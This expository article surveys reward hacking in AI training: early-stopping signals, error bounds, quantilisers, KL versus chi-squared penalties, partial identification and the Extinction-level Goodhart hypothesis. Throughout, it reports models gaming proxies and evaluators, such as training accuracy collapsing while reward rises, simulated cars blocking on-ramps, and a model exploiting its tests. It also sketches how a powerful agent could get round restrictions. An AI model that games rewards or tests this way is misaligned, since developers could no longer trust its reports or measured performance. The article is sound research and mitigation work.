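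*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) replaces the angle with the correlation r between proxy and true reward under a reference policy. Its method trains the agent against the worst reward with that correlation. The paper's lower bound on the improvement can be rewritten as a distance from the reference policy times cos(β + φ), where r = cos φ. The geometry is the same, except that each action counts in proportion to how often the reference policy takes it. This makes r easier to estimate from existing behaviour, but it puts no limit on actions the reference policy never takes. In five environments, the method had better worst-case results than the divergence penalty proposed in *Correlated Proxies* (2024).

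### Stopping rules for language models

A language model has far too many states to list its occupancy measure. According to another comment under the blog post, reinforcement learning for language models is also probably very different from steepest ascent in a polytope of occupancy measures, so the theorem may not describe it even approximately. Developers have therefore had to monitor other quantities.

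The most direct substitute is to measure the goal itself on a sample of cases. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model to solve reasoning problems, with rewards based on an evaluator's answers to questions about its solutions. Late in training, the model's accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. Stopping training when validation accuracy peaked avoided the drop but did not make the evaluator harder to fool. Giving the evaluator the correct answers to 1 per cent of the problems prevented the drop without stopping training early.

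For best-of-n sampling, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that the expected true reward has at most one peak as n grows. A developer therefore has at most one turning point to find, whereas an agent's path may meet many faces. The paper's algorithm, HedgeTune, calculates that point but needs samples of the true reward for a one-time calibration. Fitting the curves of Gao and colleagues likewise requires gold scores.

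Other methods do not require access to the goal. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses a detector of reward hacking to decide when to stop training. On Llama2-7B, this gave better answers than training to the end, with or without a KL penalty, but the judge was GPT-4, which is itself a proxy. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) comes closest to the idea of an angle. It attributes reward hacking to updates that drift away from the direction in which the model was learning, and it projects each gradient onto a set of trusted directions, which helps only if those directions serve the goal.

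A fixed number of training steps is a poor stopping rule. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, found that the point at which detectable reward hacking becomes dominant varies substantially even between runs of the same training recipe, and that the initial rate of hacking does not determine it. They therefore predict a distribution of onset times, using a simulator fitted to a few smaller runs. They also used the simulator to screen different orders of the same training tasks, and found some that allowed training to run 96.6 per cent longer without hacking.

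## Bounds on loss when the link between proxy and goal is partly unknown

Early stopping limits the damage once optimisation is under way. A developer can also ask beforehand how bad the result could be at worst, given what they know about the proxy. Useful knowledge ranges in strength from a limit on the proxy's error for every option down to a set of old records without a causal graph.

### A limit on every error

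Suppose the proxy never differs from the goal by more than ε, whichever option a the optimiser chooses. Let a* be the option with the highest goal value and â the one with the highest proxy value. Then

G(â) ≥ M(â) − ε ≥ M(a*) − ε ≥ G(a*) − 2ε

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because no option has a higher proxy value than â. Regret is therefore at most 2ε. Replacing a* with the starting option shows that harm is also at most 2ε. The overestimate is at most ε.

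The same reasoning gives a sharper bound. If X is the error M − G, then

regret ≤ X(â) − X(a*)

so only differences in the error matter. The grower's scale read 2 kg too high for every pumpkin. The first bound allows a regret of 4 kg, while the second correctly gives 0. The household robot with 10,000 actions had a proxy that overrated burning the house down by 52 points and was right about everything else. The second bound is 52, and the actual regret is 51.

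The proof needs no probabilities or causal graph, but its premise is demanding. *Correlated Proxies* argues that it does not apply to many realistic cases, because a proxy can be wrong by any amount in some states. In one of the paper's simulations, a few self-driving cars regulate traffic among human drivers, and the proxy is average speed. The self-driving cars learn to block the on-ramps. Highway traffic then flows freely, but the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely, so total commuting time has no upper limit.

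### A small error on average

Tests on a sample of cases measure a proxy's average error, which can be tiny even when the regret is large. If the robot's owner checks actions drawn at random, the expected error is 52/10,000, or 0.0052. If there were a million actions and still only one that started a fire, the expected error would be 0.000052, but maximising the proxy would still burn the house down.

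An average error limits the largest one if the test gives every option enough weight. If the average size of the error is δ and the test gives every option a probability of at least p, no single error can exceed δ/p, so regret is at most 2δ/p. For the robot, this bound is 104. A language model can produce so many different answers that p is practically zero.

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri and colleagues (2024) prove that a sufficiently low average error in a reward model guarantees low regret. But they also prove that, for any error level fixed in advance, there are realistic data distributions on which a reward model reaches that level and still leads to a policy with high regret. They find similar problems when training also penalises distance from a reference policy.

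The loss is harder to bound if the optimiser can choose options that never appear in the data. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, assumes that people have demonstrated a task and that the proxy overrates their behaviour by at most k on average. This assumption doesn't limit the proxy's error on actions that nobody demonstrated, so it gives no upper bound on the loss of any strategy that might take one.

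### Sampling from the top fraction

A quantiliser, proposed by the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor, stays within the demonstrated actions. It starts from a trusted distribution D, such as the actions a person might take, ranks them by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction q. It can make an action at most 1/q times as likely as it was under D. For any cost c(a) that is never negative,

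expected cost = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a) c(a)

where Q is the quantiliser's distribution. Sampling from the top 10 per cent therefore multiplies the expected cost by at most 10, and sampling from the top 1 per cent by at most 100. The owner doesn't need to know which actions are costly.

If the cost is the amount by which the proxy overrates an action, and its average under D is k, then

expected goal ≥ expected proxy − k/q

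For the robot, let D give all 10,000 actions the same probability, so k is 0.0052.

| Actions sampled | Chance of a fire | Average proxy | Average goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1 in 10,000 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| top 50% | 1 in 5,000 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| top 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| top 1% | 1 in 100 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| top 0.1% | 1 in 10 | 1.10 | −4.10 |
| only the highest | certain | 2.00 | −50.00 |

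The guarantee is exact in every row because the only overrated action is always among those sampled. Below 50 per cent, stricter sampling barely raises the proxy but makes a fire much more likely. An owner who knew k could use the formula to find the best fraction, but one who had never seen the fire action would probably estimate k as 0 and choose the last row.

According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary by the research institute where Taylor worked, no other strategy with the same limit on cost does better than quantilising. But the summary warns that quantilisers depend heavily on the trusted distribution and behave poorly in repeated games. Repetition may be a problem because an agent that samples from the top 10 per cent at each of ten decisions can make a particular sequence of actions up to ten billion times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution.

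The bound also requires the right kind of average. Carey examines what happens if k limits only the net overestimate, so that underrated actions can offset overrated ones. If the proxy may underrate an action by up to c, the deduction from the expected proxy grows from k/q to

(k + (1 − q)c) / q

because underestimates outside the top fraction can hide large overestimates inside it. With q at 1 per cent and c at just 1 point, the robot's deduction rises from 0.52 to 99.5. If c has no limit, the only strategy with any guarantee is to imitate D unchanged. Where the known limit is on how far the proxy can overrate an action, the best guarantee comes from either maximising the proxy or imitating D, and never from a fraction in between.

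Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks, using 380 to 3,835 human demonstrations for each. In the first, the proxy rewarded a car for being far to the right instead of for reaching the finish. In the second, it rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward instead of for moving forward. The third was a pinball game in which the proxy was the score, which a player can raise indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers.

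Agents trained to maximise the proxy exploited it in all three tasks, and the quantilisers did better on the true objective. The quantilisers substantially outperformed plain imitation only in the hopping robot task, and only when they learned from the top 1 per cent of demonstrations. In the other two tasks, they did somewhat worse than imitation, although the abstract says they outperformed the baselines. Pinball was the only task where the theory offered a useful guarantee. The trained agents only approximate a true quantiliser, which may explain part of the gap.

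### Penalties on distance

Developers of language models more often let the model maximise the proxy minus a penalty for moving away from a trusted policy, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. If D is the trusted distribution and P the new one, two ways to measure the distance are

KL = Σ P(a) log(P(a) / D(a))

χ² = Σ (P(a) − D(a))² / D(a)

A quantiliser that samples from the top fraction q has a KL divergence of log(1/q) and a chi-squared divergence of 1/q − 1. For the top 1 per cent, the KL divergence is 4.6 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms) and the chi-squared divergence is 99.

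The two measures differ most for rare outcomes. Suppose one answer in a million triggers a fault in the reward model and gets a proxy value of 100,000 but is no better than an average answer. Raising that answer's probability to 1 per cent adds about 1,000 to the average proxy.

KL ≈ 0.01 × log(0.01 / 0.000001) + 0.99 × log 0.99 ≈ 0.08

χ² ≈ 0.01² / 0.000001 = 100

KL divergence uses only the logarithm of the ten-thousandfold increase and multiplies it by the new probability, which is still small, whereas chi-squared divergence divides the squared change in probability by the old probability.

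Kwa and colleagues show that if the proxy is heavy-tailed, its average can be raised by any amount while KL stays as close to 0 as desired. Their proof raises the combined probability of all outcomes above a threshold t to c/t, for a constant c. The average then rises by at least about c, however high the threshold. KL is roughly (c/t) × log(1/P(X > t)), which shrinks to 0 as t grows because under a heavy tail the logarithm grows more slowly than t. The table applies this method to a power law with P(X > x) = 1/x³ and c = 10.

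| Threshold | New probability of exceeding it | Rise in the average proxy | KL | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 15 | 0.002 | 10 million |
| 10 million | 1 in a million | 15 | 0.00003 | 1 billion |

If the proxy were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same rise would take at least 112 nats.

If the goal has a light tail, its average approaches the starting level as KL goes to 0. Policies can therefore have an arbitrarily high proxy with almost no KL penalty and no gain in the goal. This part of the argument doesn't require the error to be independent of the goal.

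The failure causes regret but little harm. For a goal between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in the average to √(KL/2), which is 0.2 for the faulty answer above. In the example by Majka and El-Mhamdi in which strict selection drives the goal towards its minimum, even a cut-off of 30 requires a KL divergence of nearly 7 nats.

Whether training would find such policies is a separate question. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary KL penalty, reward and divergence would more likely both grow without limit, which might allow the goal to rise. They are more worried about a fixed cap on KL. For example, a model might be able to adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits the reward model, and how extreme those exploits are. To make its exploits more extreme while staying under the cap, it would have to exploit less often or lower quality. Once the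 reward is very large, it loses less by lowering quality.

A KL penalty works well if the error is independent of the goal and its tail shrinks faster than every exponential. The best policy under a penalty of weight β multiplies the old probability of each answer by a factor proportional to

e^(M/β) = e^(G/β) × e^(X/β)

Because G and X are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of the goal, which is the same as if the developer had optimised G directly with the same β. The error only adds to the KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that the average goal rises without limit as β shrinks, provided the goal has no maximum. They state this for light-tailed errors in general, but if the tail is exactly exponential, no best policy exists once β is small enough.

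To find out which case applies, they used two reward models to score 30,000 random strings of 1,024 tokens. They also used the larger model to score 16,000 strings written by a language model. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except for the larger model's scores on random strings, which were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences with extreme scores. The best one they found was so improbable that using it 1 per cent of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, while raising the average reward by only about 0.02. A developer could instead pick the best of every 630,000 ordinary answers with the same KL divergence.

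The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it can't rule out heavier tails. Light tails also don't explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured, which Kwa and colleagues suspect came from dependence between error and goal.

### The chi-squared bound

*Correlated Proxies* proves a guarantee for chi-squared. Let r be the correlation between proxy and goal under the trusted policy, and σ_M and σ_G their standard deviations there. For any new policy that does only things the trusted policy sometimes does,

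gain in goal / σ_G ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy / σ_M − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

The proof measures proxy and goal in standard deviations and uses the difference "proxy minus r times goal", whose variance under the trusted policy is 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a new policy can change the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². Applying this to the difference and rearranging gives the bound. The same inequality shows that a cap on chi-squared also caps the gain in the proxy if the proxy's variance is finite, but finite variance is not enough for a cap on KL to do the same.

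Suppose the proxy equals the goal for all answers except the faulty one, and has a standard deviation of 1 across those answers. The faulty answer raises the proxy's standard deviation to 100 and lowers its correlation with the goal to 0.01. Both terms in the brackets are then about 10, so the guaranteed gain is 0, which is also the true gain.

But a developer who estimates r from 10,000 answers has a 99 per cent chance of missing the faulty one. The estimated correlation is then 1, and the theorem's recommended penalty weight, σ_M √(1 − r²), is 0 instead of the 100 that the correct values give.

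The paper also recommends comparing the two policies' occupancy measures (how often each policy reaches each state and takes each action there) instead of their action probabilities in each state. In a simulation of diabetes care, slightly smaller insulin doses each look similar to the trusted doses, but over time they take the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The paper proves that nearly all penalties on the distance between action distributions fail to guarantee an improvement. The distance between occupancy measures and the distance between action distributions are the same when a language model gives a single reply.

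The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, with the best penalty weight for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
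| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, training caused harm in all five environments. In the pandemic and glucose simulations, switching the penalty from actions to occupancy made much more difference than switching it from KL to chi-squared. For language models, chi-squared beat KL by 0.13, which is less than the spread of the KL runs. A developer would also have to choose the penalty weight without seeing the true reward, although the paper reports that chi-squared and occupancy penalties did well over a wider range of weights.

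The bound can also be too cautious. For every correlation below 1, the paper constructs an environment in which some policy improves both proxy and goal, but no policy has a guaranteed gain above 0.

### What old records can establish

A decision-maker who has only records of proxy and goal, and no causal graph, can still put limits on the effect of an intervention. Suppose that a food inspector gives 20 per cent of a town's kitchens the top grade and that 90 per cent of these are clean:

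P(M = m) = 0.2, E[G | M = m] = 0.9

The council wants to know how many kitchens would be clean if it gave every kitchen the top grade. For the 20 per cent that already have it, nothing changes, provided that a grade from the council works like one from the inspector. Their contribution to the average is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. Nobody has seen the other 80 per cent with a top grade, so their average cleanliness x could be anything from 0 to 1:

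E[G | do(M = m)] = 0.18 + 0.8x

The answer lies between 0.18 and 0.98. Either limit could be the true value, because the records would be the same whether the grade made all the other kitchens careless or all of them clean. Statisticians call this partial identification, since the data narrow the answer down without determining it. For the two towns with identical counts of certificates, the limits are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, and the true answers, 0.5 and 0.8, both lie within them.

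The width of the interval is always 1 − P(M = m).

| Share of cases that already have the proxy value | Lowest possible average goal | Highest possible average goal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| 20% | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| 1% | 0.009 | 0.999 |
| none | 0 | 1 |

Optimisers look for unusually high proxy values, where old records provide the least information. The interval always contains the present average, so records alone can never prove or rule out harm. If half the kitchens without a top grade are clean, the present average is 0.58, and the council's plan could lower or raise it by up to 0.40.

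Causal assumptions narrow the interval. If the council is sure that a top grade makes no kitchen dirtier, the lower limit rises to 0.58. If it also assumes that the other kitchens would do no better with the grade than those that already have it, the upper limit falls to 0.9. A small trial is safer than relying on either assumption. Giving the top grade to a random 5 per cent of kitchens would change the town's expected average by at most 0.02, and comparing those kitchens with the rest would show the grade's effect.

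### Losses as large as extinction

All these bounds take the set of options as given, but some arguments about advanced AI concern agents that find options nobody had thought of. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) formulate the most extreme version as Extinction-level Goodhart's law, the hypothesis that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if an agent pursued it far enough. They take no position on whether it is true, but ask what a formal model must contain before it can help evaluate a typical argument for it.

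| Step in the argument | What a model must contain |
|---|---|
| People cannot specify their values exactly | Concepts such as "human" or "harm" are not basic elements of the model |
| An agent with a misspecified goal gains by disrupting its environment | The agent can alter or dismantle almost anything |
| Enough disruption kills everyone | Some outcomes represent extinction |
| A powerful agent gets round restrictions | At least one of these: other agents that respond flexibly, the ability to copy itself, restrictions that are part of the environment, or dynamics its designer did not know about |

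The model's builder must also have tried to make it resemble reality, and a rigorous proof requires that experts can work out near-optimal strategies in it. Nobody can solve the real world, which has all the properties in the table, and the simple decision problems that can be solved lack most of them. Kovarik and colleagues therefore raise the possibility that current scientific methods could not detect such a risk, if real, because testing for it empirically might mean building the dangerous system.

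The robot that can burn the house down fails the first of these conditions, and so does Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which beauty is a basic feature. Their theorem about arbitrarily low floors is therefore not much evidence for extinction. The quantiliser's bound is not much evidence against it either, because it holds only if the agent keeps sampling as its designers intended. MIRI's partial answer is that a quantiliser will rarely hand its decisions to a maximiser if doing so is bizarre under the trusted distribution.

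General theorems are still relevant. The 2ε bound holds for any set of options, including those in the real world, so it applies even if a model doesn't include humans or extinction. The dispute is about whether ε can be small, and the first step of the argument is that it can't. Kovarik and colleagues accept that researchers might learn something by studying parts of the problem separately in simpler models. For example, METR's records of GPT-5.6 Sol exploiting its tests are relevant to the fourth step but not the third.

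Kovarik and colleagues are pessimistic about formal methods because they judge that each condition makes a model more complex, but they do not prove that no solvable model can meet all the conditions. The hypothesis concerns only the limit of unlimited optimisation. Even if it is true, a developer would need to know how much optimisation it takes to cause a disaster, and Kovarik and colleagues do not attempt the quantitative version that would address this.
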